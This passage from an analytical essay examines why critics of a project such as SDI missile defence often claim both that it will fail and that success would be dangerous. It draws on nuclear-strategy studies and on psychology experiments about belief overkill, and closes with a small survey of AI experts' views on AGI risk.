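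- *Jeopardy*: the change may be feasible, and even desirable in isolation, but it endangers something that people have already achieved.

Futility is a feasibility objection with *F* close to zero. Dunn (1991), in *A New Book by Albert Hirschman*, points out that this makes it a rather weak reason not to act. Hearing that an attractive plan will have no important consequences is discouraging, but much less so than hearing that it will have terrible ones. In the formula, a project that neither helps nor harms is worth about as much as not trying.

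Perversity is a feasibility objection, though it is easily mistaken for a desirability objection because both involve harm. In a perversity objection, the plan fails and the attempt does great harm, as when a reform meant to reduce poverty increases it. Jeopardy is usually a desirability objection, because the plan achieves its aim but does damage elsewhere.

As with the Pledge's claim about a limited system, the classification depends on the aim. Hirschman takes Edmund Burke's attack on the French Revolution as a model of perversity, since Burke argued that the French sought liberty and would get an oligarchy. Dunn instead reads Burke as making a jeopardy argument, that the democratic rebuilding of the state would destroy existing civil rights. They agree about what Burke feared but differ over what the revolutionaries were trying to do. The claim that SDI would make nuclear war more likely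 also depends on the aim. If the aim was to shoot down missiles, the claim is a desirability objection. If the aim was to make Americans safer, it is a perversity argument, and SDI could count as a failure even if it hit every target.

Hirschman thought it was difficult to argue both that a reform will backfire and that it will have no effect, and he observed that the two arguments generally come from different critics. They conflict if each is stated as a certainty, but a critic can coherently think there is a 70 per cent chance that the reform does nothing and a 30 per cent chance that it causes a disaster.

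Hirschman was mainly interested in conservatives, but noted that any group out of power may use the same arguments. Putting an argument in one of his categories does not refute it. Sunstein (2022), in *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, finds that evidence sometimes supports these objections, though they are often speculative.

In his own work on poor countries, Hirschman took seriously the harm a failed attempt could do. According to *In praise of possibility* (Alacevich, 2021), he feared that if overly ambitious development plans collapsed, the frustrated hopes might lead to violence. In such a case *F* could be much worse than −5, and a low chance of success would be a strong reason not to start.

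### The borrowed kettle

In *Jokes and Their Relation to the Unconscious* (1905), Sigmund Freud describes a man whose neighbour accuses him of returning a borrowed kettle with a hole in it. The man answers that he never borrowed the kettle, that it already had a hole when he got it, and that he gave it back undamaged. Any one of these replies would clear him, but each contradicts the other two.

SDI's critics could say "it will not work, and it would be bad if it did" without contradicting themselves, because the second half only describes what would follow if the project worked. Lawyers routinely argue this way. The man with the kettle could have avoided contradicting himself too, by saying that he never borrowed it but that, if he had, the hole was already there.

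The two objections contradict each other when a critic claims that the technology will work, instead of saying what would happen if it did. Suppose a critic argues that money spent on a missile shield is wasted because the shield will never stop Soviet warheads, and later argues that the shield will let Washington strike first without fear of retaliation. The first argument requires *p*, the probability that the shield works, to be near zero, and the second requires it to be near one. We can check for this contradiction by asking the critic for a single value of *p* and using it in both arguments.

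A critic can also retreat from one objection to another without contradiction, provided they admit to having given up the first and don't return to it in front of a new audience. The blog Waggish, discussing Hirschman's book, notes that critics often fall back on futility, arguing that even if welfare does not make people poorer or waste much money, it still won't do any good.

Other conflicts disappear once we ask what causes the harm. *Can We Count on Missile Defense?*, which attacked the George W. Bush administration's plans, argued that none of the available approaches was likely to work in the foreseeable future and that deployment would lead to a new arms race. Both claims can be true because rival governments would respond to the deployment itself, well before anyone knew how the system would perform in a war. The arms race therefore belongs in *F* as well as *W*.

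Sometimes the conflicting views belong to different people. In an essay on theories of capitalism, Hirschman (1982) found contradictory critiques that had developed at great length with almost no communication between them. A movement can likewise include engineers who think a shield is hopeless and strategists who fear it may well work. Quoting one against the other shows that the movement disagrees about *p*, but not that any member holds contradictory views.

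Even when a critic's two objections are consistent, arguing the first well can weaken the second. The danger from success enters the formula as *pW*. If *W* is −100, persuading an audience that *p* is 0.1 rather than 0.5 changes *pW* from −50 to −10. A stronger technical argument therefore gives listeners less reason to think about what a working shield would do.

Critics still have a good reason to make both arguments, because they are usually trying to persuade people who disagree with them. Someone who puts *W* at −100 can say to a supporter who puts it at +100, "Even if you are right about the benefits, the odds are too poor." This is honest as long as the critic makes clear whose values the argument uses. But the critic then has to show that the odds are worse than one in twenty, based on the figures above.

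### Does asking for proof concede the principle?

In 2001 the Bush administration wanted to deploy a national missile defence, and prominent opponents cited test results and costs against it. According to Spencer (2001), in *Missile-Defense Critics*, Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said there was "not a shred of evidence" that it worked. The Carnegie Endowment (2001), a think tank, warned that the technology for a reliable defence did not yet exist and that the systems had performed poorly even in carefully choreographed tests.

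The economist James K. Galbraith thought it was a mistake to argue for delaying deployment of national missile defense until the system had proved itself. In *The folly of national missile defense*, a 2001 article for the magazine *Dissent*, he wrote that opponents who took this approach "concede the principle that a working system would be a good thing".

As a point of logic, he was wrong. "Do not deploy it until it works" states a necessary condition for deployment, and someone who says it can still object to deploying a system that works. Similarly, a passenger who refuses to board a plane without a pilot can also refuse to board one with a pilot because of where it is going.

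He was largely right about the politics. When people say "not until", listeners reasonably expect them to agree once the condition is met, and a critic who has only asked for proof will have little to say when someone provides it. Spencer, who supported missile defence, answered Daschle with test results. That was a fair reply to what Daschle had said, but it would not have answered someone who feared a working system.

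Critics can easily avoid the concession by stating both objections. In the Congressional Record (2001) for 12 June, a member of the House answers an official who had asked whether something was better than nothing. The member says the question assumes both that the "something" works, which it did not, and that deployment "will not subject the country to even greater security dangers". A later successful test would have addressed only the first assumption. Galbraith's complaint therefore applies to critics who leave out the second assumption, not to everyone who asks for proof.

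Galbraith himself argued that missile defences are "globally dangerous whether the system works or not". In the formula, this means that *W* and *F* are both negative, so the attempt is a bad idea at any value of *p*. He nevertheless added a feasibility objection, that decoys could easily defeat the system. This fits awkwardly with his claim that Russia and China would no longer feel secure in their ability to retaliate, since they would have little reason to fear a system they could easily defeat.

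Galbraith partly answered this with the old worry that the United States might strike first, leaving the defence only a few surviving missiles to stop. But those missiles could carry decoys too. He could hold both objections only if Russian and Chinese planners assumed that the shield might work better than he expected. Military planners may well be that cautious, but then much of the danger he described would come from their fear of the shield and would exist even if every interceptor missed.

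## Why a better missile defence can be more dangerous or less

James Galbraith's case against missile defence in 2001 included an old worry, that a shield too weak to stop a full Russian attack might still stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike. The formula *pW* + (1 − *p*)*F* has no room for this, because it gives success a single value, *W*. A missile defence can be good enough for one job and useless for another, so we need a separate value for each capability level. If an attempt might end in failure or at any of four levels, it is worth

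*p*₀*F* + *p*₁*W*₁ + *p*₂*W*₂ + *p*₃*W*₃ + *p*₄*W*₄

where *p*₀ is the chance of failure and *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the chances of ending at each level.

Better engineering makes the higher levels more likely, which can be good or bad depending on the value of each level. Suppose *W*₁ is +10, *W*₂ is −100 and *W*₄ is +50. A breakthrough that raises a defence from level 1 to level 2 makes the result worse by 110, while one that raises it from level 2 to level 4 makes the result better by 150. Someone with these values should want the engineers to stop before level 2 or continue to level 4.

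### Four levels of defence

*Crisis stability* is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. In 1985 the staff of the Office of Technology Assessment evaluated crisis stability at each of four levels of added defence, usually assuming that both superpowers had reached the same level.

| Level | What the defence could do | Crisis stability if both sides had it |
|---|---|---|
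| 1 | Save a useful fraction of land-based missiles, with little or no protection for cities | Somewhat better, if vulnerable missiles were a danger to begin with |
| 2 ("either/or") | Save most land-based missiles or most cities, but not both | Much the most worrying |
| 3 | Save most land-based missiles, though an attacker could still destroy many cities by aiming everything at them | Quite high |
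| 4 | Leave an attacker unable to count on destroying any city | High |

A leader who expects to gain nothing from a nuclear war might still start one because he thinks the other side is about to attack and that striking second would be even worse. The staff therefore compared the results of striking first and striking second.

The argument for level 1 was that American missile silos had become vulnerable. The Department of Defense estimated that Soviet SS-18 missiles could destroy 80 per cent of the Minuteman missiles in their silos. Defending the silos would make such an attack less tempting, and the defence would not have to be very good, since a country can lose many of its missiles and still retaliate. Analysts who trusted American submarines and bombers to deter an attack thought this defence unnecessary. Mobile missiles might also have deterred an attack for less money.

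At level 2 a country has enough interceptors to protect its missiles or its cities. An attacker might hesitate because it does not know which the country will choose. But the country might also destroy most of its rival's missiles and then use its own defence against the weakened retaliation. The staff feared that each side might see a chance of survival "by striking first, and only by striking first".

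Level 3 removes most of that temptation because a first strike can no longer destroy the other side's missiles. The staff compared level 3 to a world without defences in which both countries kept their nuclear forces somewhere invulnerable. At level 4, an attacker could expect to destroy few targets or none and would still risk similar damage in return.

These are rough judgements. The staff wrote that the net effects on crisis stability were too complex for their study to analyse adequately, and they assumed that the defences would keep working against countermeasures. Neither country could go straight to level 4. The staff quoted Keith Payne, a supporter of strategic defence, who wrote that a comprehensive defence could not "spring forth fully formed". Both superpowers might spend years at something like level 2 first, so anyone estimating the value of level 4 has to subtract the risk of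 those years.

### How a weak shield can encourage a first strike

Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads on land-based missiles and a defence that can stop 200. If one side fires all of its warheads at the other's cities, 800 get through, so the defence cannot protect the population.

Suppose one side strikes first and aims at the other's missiles. If it destroys 85 per cent of them, the victim has 150 warheads left, and the attacker's defence can stop them all. The attacker does not need its whole force for this, even though the victim has a defence too, because a missile can carry ten warheads. The victim's 1,000 warheads may therefore sit in only 100 silos, and a few hundred accurate hits could destroy most of those silos.

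If the silos are well protected, however, a first strike destroys only 20 per cent of the victim's force. That leaves 800 warheads, and 600 of them get through the missile defence.

| Situation | Warheads left to retaliate | Warheads that hit the country that struck first |
|---|---|---|
| No defences, strike destroys 85 per cent | 150 | 150 |
| Defences, strike destroys 85 per cent | 150 | 0 |
| Defences and protected silos, strike destroys 20 per cent | 800 | 600 |

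Without defences, an attacker that strikes first is still hit by 150 warheads, which ought to deter any government. With defences and vulnerable silos, the attacker may escape retaliation completely. With protected silos, striking first reduces the number of warheads that hit the attacker from 800 to 600, which gains little because most of the important targets would be destroyed either way. In *Strategic Defenses* (1994), a study of limited defences, the arms control specialist Steve Fetter notes that raising the explosive power of an already enormous attack by a third would increase deaths by only 5 to 12 per cent.

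"It cannot protect cities" and "it invites a first strike" can therefore both be true of the same system. The defence is equally capable in both cases, but it faces 1,000 warheads in the first and 150 in the second. Signers of the Pledge of Non-Participation who held both views needed only to explain that each view was about a different attack.

The example gives a rough rule. If the full force is *N* warheads, *S* of them survive a first strike, and the defence can stop *D*, the danger is greatest when *D* is larger than *S* but well short of *N*. If *D* is smaller than *S*, some of the retaliation gets through. If *D* is close to *N*, neither side needs to strike first because its defence can stop nearly everything anyway. When a first strike destroys 85 per cent of the force, the dangerous range for *D* runs from 150 almost to 1,000. When it destroys 20 per cent, the range starts at 800.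 Protecting silos narrows the range by increasing *S*.

This is why it matters what the interceptors protect. The Office of Technology Assessment's staff thought a defence confined to missile silos would be relatively stabilising, but one that covered cities and left the silos exposed would give both sides a reason to fire early. The staff added that if the Soviets built more of the ground-based interceptors they already had around Moscow, they would have to choose in peacetime whether to cover cities, silos or both, because each group of interceptors could protect only a fixed area.

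In *Star Wars* (1986), a published debate, the critic Lionel Abel questioned a claim by John Pike, who opposed SDI, that if both sides had leaky defences, whichever struck first could significantly limit the damage from retaliation. Abel reasonably objected that he could see how a better leaky defence on one side would create an inequality of power, but not how equal defences would. With equal defences, the advantage goes to whichever side strikes first. Either country could be that side, so both have a reason to hurry. The physicist George Chapline, asked about leaky defences, said he was not aware of any rigorous arguments on the point.

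### What happens with real arsenals

Real forces include submarines, which are very hard to find at sea. The Office of Technology Assessment's staff worked through a case with 1985 forces in which the Soviets fire 5,000 warheads at 1,000 American silos holding 2,800 warheads. Without defences, the United States loses nearly all its silos but still has about 4,500 warheads on submarines at sea, and almost all of these reach their targets.

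If each side has a defence that can stop 1,250 warheads, the American defence saves a quarter of the silos, and with them 700 warheads, so 5,200 warheads survive. The Soviet defence then stops 1,250, and 3,950 get through. Equal defences therefore reduce American retaliation by 550 warheads, even though the United States uses its own as efficiently as possible.

This is because the Soviets were using 5,000 warheads against silos that contained 2,800. Each Soviet warhead that the American defence stopped therefore saved, on average, only 0.56 of an American warhead, while each American warhead that the Soviet defence stopped was a full warhead lost. The United States would have needed a defence nearly twice as capable as the Soviet one to break even. The staff credited Glenn Kent of RAND, a research institute that works for the military, with pointing this out.

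But 3,950 warheads are thousands more than needed to ruin the Soviet Union. In 1985 the submarines kept *S* so high that a defence of this size was far from the dangerous range. An analyst could accept the arithmetic and think, as some did, that a few hundred warheads made no difference.

Fetter's figures are more worrying because he assumed much smaller forces, about 3,500 American warheads and 3,000 Russian ones. He considered a defence that could stop up to 100 warheads fired by accident or by a rogue commander. After a surprise attack in peacetime, 1,100 American warheads would survive, but only 130 would get through such a defence. About 830 Russian warheads would survive, and fewer than 30 would get through.

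It may seem strange that a defence built to stop 100 warheads could stop so many more. Fetter gives three reasons:

- Some of the interceptors would be in orbit. If missiles rise from bases all over Russia instead of from one place, more interceptors are close enough to attack them.
- A country that has just suffered a surprise attack probably can't launch everything at once. A slower launch gives more interceptors time to come into range.
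- Against a small attack, the defence can take several shots at each warhead. Against a large one, it can spread its shots and stop a greater number while missing a greater share. In Fetter's simple illustration, a system that would stop 99 warheads out of 100 could stop 320 out of 600.

Fetter's results depend heavily on surprise. If both countries had put their forces on alert during a crisis, about 900 American or 540 Russian warheads would get through. Most analysts thought a nuclear attack was more likely to follow a long crisis than to come without warning. Even 30 Russian warheads could kill 5 to 10 million people, so an American president would have to be desperate or very badly advised to try a surprise attack. Fetter's stronger point is that military planners assume the worst about their own weapons and the best about an opponent's. Russian planners who counted on only 30 warheads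 would probably want more missiles or keep more of them ready to fire, and either would increase the risk of an accident.

Fetter also concluded that deep cuts in missiles and limited defences are a bad combination. If each side had only 1,000 warheads in total, at best a few dozen would survive a first strike and get through the other's defence. SDI officials had wanted both. Cuts make a nearly perfect defence easier to build because they reduce *N*, but they also reduce *S*, so even a modest defence can reach the dangerous range.

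### Glaser's case against good defences

Most critics of leaky defences did not object to a perfect one, but the political scientist Charles Glaser did. In *Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad*, a 1984 article in *International Security*, he wrote that he thought the superpowers might not be safer if both had extremely good defences than when each could destroy the other.

One of his arguments was that such a world would be fragile. If neither side could deliver any warheads, the first side able to get ten through could threaten ten cities without fear of retaliation. Because a small technical advance could matter so much, both governments would have strong reasons to look for one and to suspect each other of having found one. Nuclear retaliation is more robust because it takes a very large change to upset it. When each side can deliver thousands of warheads, a rival that finds a way to deliver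 a hundred more gains almost nothing.

Glaser also thought that fear of nuclear war had discouraged the superpowers from fighting with conventional weapons. If perfect defences removed that fear, a large conventional war might become more likely. A defence against ballistic missiles would also not stop bombers, cruise missiles or a bomb smuggled into a harbour.

The Office of Technology Assessment's staff had some of the same doubts about their upper levels. At level 3, they wrote, the Soviets might be more tempted to use force if they saw less risk of escalation, although American leaders might also be more willing to resist. At level 4, bombs could still be smuggled in. And because nobody could test a defence against a full attack, a country might reach level 4 without knowing it. Its enemy might think an attack would probably fail, while its own leaders still felt too unsure of the defence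 to give up their nuclear weapons.

Glaser's argument is more convincing the more we credit nuclear fear for the peace between the superpowers. In *Roundtable XXIII-11*, Talmadge, Narang and colleagues associate him with Kenneth Waltz and Robert Jervis, who held that mutual vulnerability had transformed world politics. Readers who think the superpowers had other good reasons not to fight will put less weight on the danger of conventional war. In any case, a nearly perfect defence would make a nuclear war far less deadly, so the chance of war would have to rise a lot to outweigh that benefit.

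Most of Glaser's case is purely a desirability objection. He assumes the defence works as well as its engineers hoped, so a successful test would not answer his objection. His point about fragility is more mixed, since it is partly a prediction that a perfect defence would not stay perfect. *Variable MADness*, a blog post on nuclear strategy by strategicsimplicity, attributes to Glaser and Jervis the view that mutual assured destruction is "a fact, not a policy". If that is right, the superpowers could not have escaped it by building defences, and Glaser's perfectly defended world was only a thought experiment.

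### How supporters of defence replied

Supporters' most direct reply was that the existing standoff was less safe than critics supposed. The Heritage Foundation's *Basing Deterrence on Strategic Defense* warned that deterrence by offensive weapons could be unstable in a severe crisis, even if the two sides were equally matched, and that without defences nothing would protect people if deterrence failed. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2022) similarly complains that advocates of mutual vulnerability presumed it would be stable. If this is right, every level of defence looks better by comparison, but the order of the levels does not change, so level 2 could still be worse than level 1.

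Colin Gray, who led the National Institute for Public Policy in 1985, rejected the usual idea of stability. He wanted Western governments to have a real prospect of defeating the Soviet Union in a nuclear war and surviving it, and he called mutual deterrence "strategic stalemate". By his standard, a defence that unsettled Soviet planners might be succeeding. Gray and his critics could not settle this disagreement by calculating the results of first strikes, because they wanted different outcomes.

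Other supporters argued that uncertainty would deter an attack. An attacker facing a defence cannot know which targets will survive, and cautious generals do not start wars whose outcome they cannot predict. This is a good argument at level 1, where the attacker faces massive retaliation whatever happens. It is weaker at level 2, because leaders would also be uncertain about what would happen if they waited.

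A more practical reply was also available, that the superpowers could manage the dangerous years. Payne thought they were likely to pass through such a period unless they took precautions well in advance. Anna called managing the transition one of the most challenging aspects of strategic defence. Governments could harden their missile silos or make the missiles mobile, so that more would survive a first strike. They could rely more on bombers and cruise missiles, which are too slow for a sudden disarming attack. Or they could agree in advance on how many missiles and interceptors each side would have at every stage. In 1985, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's staff, nobody had yet specified such an agreement in detail.

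### Nitze's tests

In a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985, Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, proposed conditions for deploying a missile defence. He hoped for about ten years of deep cuts in nuclear arms, then a gradual shift to non-nuclear defences, and eventually a world without nuclear weapons. *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter in a biography of Nitze, describes his aim as connecting Reagan's "romantic vision" to a more achievable transition.

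He wanted a defence to be effective, survivable and cheaper to add to than to overcome. Time reported the conditions about survival and cost that same month, and Reagan wrote both into his directive in May. Both conditions rest on the idea that a technical fault can cause political harm. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's staff, the worst case for survival would be two defences in space, each of which could be destroyed only by the other. Each government would then have a powerful reason to use its own system before losing it.

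The cost test works similarly. Suppose getting one more warhead through costs the Soviets $10 million, and stopping it costs the United States $20 million. The Soviets can defeat the defence by spending half as much, so it will not work for long, and they have a good reason to build more missiles. Here "it will not work" and "it will start an arms race" have the same cause, and evidence for one is evidence for the other. If stopping the warhead costs only $5 million, both objections become weaker.

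Nitze's tests therefore cover an important class of cases in which feasibility and desirability are connected, but they leave out the problem of the first strike. A defence could survive attack, be cheap to expand and work against a retaliation already weakened by a first strike, a combination that makes striking first attractive. Nitze dealt with this danger separately by proposing to negotiate the transition with the Soviets, though he said they would not have a veto.

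The cost test also assumed that Soviet leaders would stop building missiles once building more was a waste of money. They had said repeatedly that they would respond to SDI with more offensive weapons and countermeasures. The Office of Technology Assessment's staff thought they might do so, at least for a time, even if it cost more than the American defences. If the costs were unclear, both countries might go through several expensive rounds of building before anyone could tell who was winning.

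There was no agreed design to price, so the costs were very unclear and neither side's estimates were worth much. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* cites a Soviet claim that countermeasures would cost only 1 to 2 per cent as much as the defence. It concluded that countermeasures would cost more than critics alleged and probably work less well, and that comparative cost was "no longer" a sound reason to oppose SDI.

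Congress wrote the tests into the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1986, which required the president to certify that a system was survivable and cost-effective at the margin before anyone could deploy it. Pentagon officials later preferred to talk about whether a defence would be affordable. That test is much easier to pass because it depends on the American budget and not on what the Soviets would have to spend in reply, and a rich country can afford a defence that a poorer rival can overcome for less money.

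In the Missile Defense Act of 1991, Congress asked for a defence that would be highly effective against small attacks but "below a threshold that would bring into question strategic stability". Fetter estimated that the smallest system able to meet the first requirement would need roughly 1,000 interceptors in space and 500 on the ground. By his calculations, even this system was enough to threaten both countries' ability to retaliate.

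## Why people who think a project harmful also expect it to fail

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) answered nine objections to the idea that a machine could think. In the one he called "Heads in the Sand", people feel that thinking machines would have dreadful consequences and conclude, "Let us hope and believe that they cannot do so."

If thinking machines would be worse than a failure to build them, it is reasonable to hope they are impossible, but how dreadful they would be is no evidence about whether anyone can build them. Turing remarked that people seldom openly argue that machines cannot think because the consequences would be dreadful, but that the argument affects most of those who consider the subject. He expected it to be especially strong among intellectuals, who value the power of thought more than others do and tend to base their belief in human superiority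 on it. He thought the argument too weak to need refuting and suggested consolation instead.

Turing gave no evidence that people reason this way. If they do, that would help explain why critics of a project so often argue both that it will not work and that it would be bad if it did. Scientists had professional reasons for putting their technical objections to SDI first, which may explain what they chose to say but not what they believed. The computer scientist John McCarthy accused some of SDI's critics of wishful thinking, which is close to Turing's charge.

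### Belief overkill

The political scientist Robert Jervis described a broader version of the habit in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), using the debate over a nuclear test ban treaty as his example. Supporters of the ban generally believed that testing seriously endangered health, caused international tension, and would not lead to much better weapons. Opponents generally disagreed on all three points. But the health effects of fallout have no bearing on whether a test helps engineers design a warhead. Like SDI's critics, supporters of the ban were in effect saying both that the tests did harm and that they would not achieve their purpose.

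It is suspicious that people divide into two camps with opposite answers to all three questions. If the questions were unrelated and the evidence on each were evenly balanced, so that people split half and half, only one person in four should have all three answers on the same side. If the evidence favoured the same side on every question, most people should be in that camp rather than divided between two.

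In *Psychology and Security*, Jervis recalls that Democrats in the 1950s criticised the Eisenhower administration both for missing chances to negotiate and for neglecting American military strength. He wonders whether he, too, had simply wanted to find as many grounds as possible to criticise Republicans.

The psychologist Jonathan Baron later studied this habit under the name *belief overkill*, the tendency to think that every consideration favours one's own side, even when the considerations are logically independent. In *Belief Overkill in Political Judgments* (2009), he asked people on the web to judge the positions of invented election candidates. People who liked a candidate's other positions tended to count a given position in the candidate's favour too. In a few cases they treated the same position as a strength in a candidate they favoured and a weakness in others.

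Other people can reinforce the belief that a harmful project will also fail. Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto, in *What is Right is Right*, argue that people give issues a moral meaning and construct factual-sounding justifications for their moral views, and that those around them reinforce both. A student who joined a campus campaign against SDI because of the risk of war would soon have heard technical objections about decoys and lasers from people he already trusted.

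### What the experiments found

The best-tested experiment concerns risk and benefit. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) asked 213 University of Oregon students to rate the risk and benefit of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. Each student then read a short text about each technology and rated it again. Depending on the group, the texts argued that the technology had high risk, low risk, high benefit or low benefit, and didn't mention the other quality.

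Students who read that nuclear power carried little risk lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their rating of its benefit from 5.25 to 6.02, although they had read nothing about benefits. Across the 12 combinations of text and technology, the two ratings tended to move in opposite directions (correlation −0.75).

That correlation is between group averages, and individual students were much less consistent. The texts changed the rating they were meant to change in only half of the trials. Even in those trials, the other rating shifted as predicted only 45 per cent of the time. It did not change in 31 per cent of them and moved the opposite way in 23 per cent.

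In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues registered their plans in advance and repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The correlations, −0.87 and −0.84, were stronger than in the original. The average changes were as follows:

| What the text argued | Rating of the quality it left out | Average change, in points out of ten |
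|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk | −0.14, where the theory predicts a rise |

In the last row, people who learned that something was dangerous decided that it was also less useful, but people who learned that it was not very useful did not decide that it was more dangerous. If the same holds for large projects, dreading a project makes people doubt that it will achieve much, but not the other way around.

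Finucane and colleagues thought that people judge both the risk and the benefit of a technology from their general feeling about it. In a separate experiment, they asked 54 Australian students to rate 23 items. Students who had about five seconds per item linked high risk with low benefit more strongly than those who could take their time, which fits the idea that people fall back on feelings when they can't stop to think. Efendic and colleagues did not repeat this experiment. They point out that nobody has shown that feelings cause the link, and that people may simply take "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good.

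These ratings also don't match the two objections exactly. Someone can think nuclear power brings society little benefit and still be certain that reactors generate electricity. An experiment closer to the feasibility objection would test whether moral disapproval changes people's predictions about what will work.

One of the three studies in *What Dilemma?* (Liu and Ditto, 2013), described in Pacific Standard's *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'*, surveyed 1,567 visitors to a psychology website. Participants said whether each of four practices would be wrong even if it achieved its aims: the death penalty, forceful interrogation of terrorism suspects, embryonic stem cell research and teaching teenagers about condoms. They then estimated the costs and benefits of each. The more firmly people held that teaching about condoms was wrong even if it prevented pregnancy and disease, the less they believed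 that condoms prevented either.

The researchers found the same pattern with the footbridge dilemma, a philosophical puzzle in which someone can stop a runaway trolley from killing several people by pushing a large man into its path. People who thought it wrong to push him also thought his body less likely to stop the trolley. They had no special knowledge of trolleys, so this estimate most likely came from their disapproval.

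A survey can't show which belief came first. As Liu, Wojcik and Ditto acknowledge in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, people might oppose the death penalty because they think it does not deter murderers. To test whether moral views can change factual beliefs, Liu and Ditto gave each participant an essay arguing that the death penalty was either right or wrong in itself. The essays didn't mention deterrence or mistaken convictions. Participants who read the essay against the death penalty came to see it as more immoral, less likely to prevent crime and more likely to kill innocent people. Those who read the essay in favour shifted the other way on all three points.

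In the survey, the link was stronger in people with strong moral convictions and in those who considered themselves well informed. It was also somewhat stronger among conservatives, but Liu and Ditto, quoted in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*, stress that this difference was modest and that the link appeared across the political spectrum. The Project's own view is that skilled reasoners may be especially prone to the habit, because predictions about consequences leave them so much room to interpret the evidence. If so, scientific training would offer little protection. A University of Chicago dissertation by Cao (2026) found that moral conviction made people more confident in their factual judgements but not more accurate.

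Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, studied people who reject a problem because they dislike the proposed solution. In one of their four studies, participants read the same scientific forecast of global warming, paired with different policies for dealing with it. According to Duke Today's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014), 22 per cent of Republicans accepted the forecast when the policy was government regulation, such as a carbon tax, and 55 per cent did when the policy relied on the free market. Supporters of gun control showed a similar bias about crime. This is Turing's objection applied to policy. The same bias could affect views of AI, since someone who would hate to see governments restrict AI has a motive to doubt that it will ever be powerful enough to need restricting.

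Direct replications of the death penalty essays and the solution aversion studies are hard to find, so the evidence from them is weaker than the evidence on risk and benefit. But risk and benefit match the two objections only roughly, and these experiments come closer.

### Supporters do it too

The same habit led people to judge a technology more favourably when they read the replication's low-risk or high-benefit texts. For example, people who read that a technology was very useful judged it safer, although the text did not mention safety.

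Liu and colleagues give an example from Nebraska, where legislators abolished the death penalty in May 2015 over the governor's veto. Supporters of abolition argued that executions were immoral and did not deter crime. The governor argued that executions were compatible with Catholic teaching and good for public safety. On each side, the moral argument and the argument about effects supported the same policy.

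A leader who feels that a policy is necessary may also persuade himself that it will work, according to notes on Jervis (1988) at adambrown.info, a political science site. Supporters of a missile shield were open to this mistake. Anyone who found it intolerable to live under the threat of Soviet retaliation had a motive to think that engineers could provide an alternative, but the horror of nuclear war is not evidence about whether laser defenses would work.

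### When the two beliefs agree for good reason

Some beliefs fit together because the things they describe are connected. Jervis calls this *rational consistency*, and the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki, a set of student notes on his book, gives the example of expecting two of one's friends to like each other. It would be unfair to accuse someone of belief overkill just for giving two reasons against the same thing.

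Suppose a hospital is considering an AI system that reads X-rays, and a doctor finds that it makes unpredictable mistakes. She concludes that it will not be able to replace radiologists and that patients will suffer if the hospital relies on it. She expects the system to fail and to do harm for the same reason, so evidence that it had become reliable should weaken both conclusions.

A system's unreliability does not support the fear that it will work so well that radiologists lose their jobs, and better performance makes that fear more pressing. A doctor who holds this fear and also insists that the system will never be any good needs separate evidence for the fear and the prediction.

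Single facts that support both a feasibility objection and a desirability objection in the strict sense are harder to find, but there are some. For example, a hostile and determined rival will work hard to defeat a missile shield, and may also react more dangerously to one it can't defeat. Similarly, critics who discover that a project's promoters have exaggerated their test results have reason to doubt the promoters' other assurances too, including any about what would happen if the project succeeded.

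Beliefs about consequences can also shape moral views, as they should. *Death Penalty Beliefs* (Miske, 2019) found that correcting people's factual misconceptions reduced their support for the death penalty. Someone who opposes executions partly because they believe executions do not deter murder is not letting one belief distort the other.

People can also keep the two questions apart. Many of the physicists polled about SDI expected a defence of missile silos to work, yet most opposed deployment. Belief overkill is common enough to make a critic's second objection worth checking, but we cannot assume it in any particular critic.

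### Does the pattern hold for AI?

A small survey suggests that the people most afraid of advanced AI are more likely to expect it, which is the opposite of what we would see if dread of a technology generally led people to doubt it. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and received 111 responses from AI experts. Respondents rated their agreement with several statements about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

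| Statement | AI safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

Safety researchers were by far the most worried about catastrophe and also the most inclined to think that existing methods would succeed. These averages come from very few people. The safety researchers' figures are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions, and most of the safety researchers in the sample had taken part in the same fellowship programme. Still, the gaps between them and the academics are large, and it would be surprising if a bigger sample reversed them.

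The most likely explanation is that people come to expect AGI before they worry about it. Someone who thinks AGI is impossible has no reason to fear it or to make a career of preventing its dangers. Field suggests instead that sceptics are unfamiliar with AI safety research, since respondents who knew its terminology tended to be more worried. But people who don't expect AGI would have little reason to learn the terminology. Field also had respondents read short passages, some of them warnings about AI, and their opinions barely changed, which counts against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments.

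Respondents who wanted AGI soon tended to agree that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, with an average score of 3.4, while those who thought nobody should ever build AGI averaged 1.8. So if the aim is AGI under human control, the people who most dislike the project do expect it to fail, and its supporters expect it to succeed.

This could be belief overkill, but it need not be. Whether people can switch off a dangerous machine bears directly on whether they should build it, whereas fallout has little to do with warhead design. Field's respondents also didn't give answers that all favored the same side. Those in industry were the most likely to think that catastrophic risks were overstated, but the least likely to agree that safety work slows progress and wastes time.

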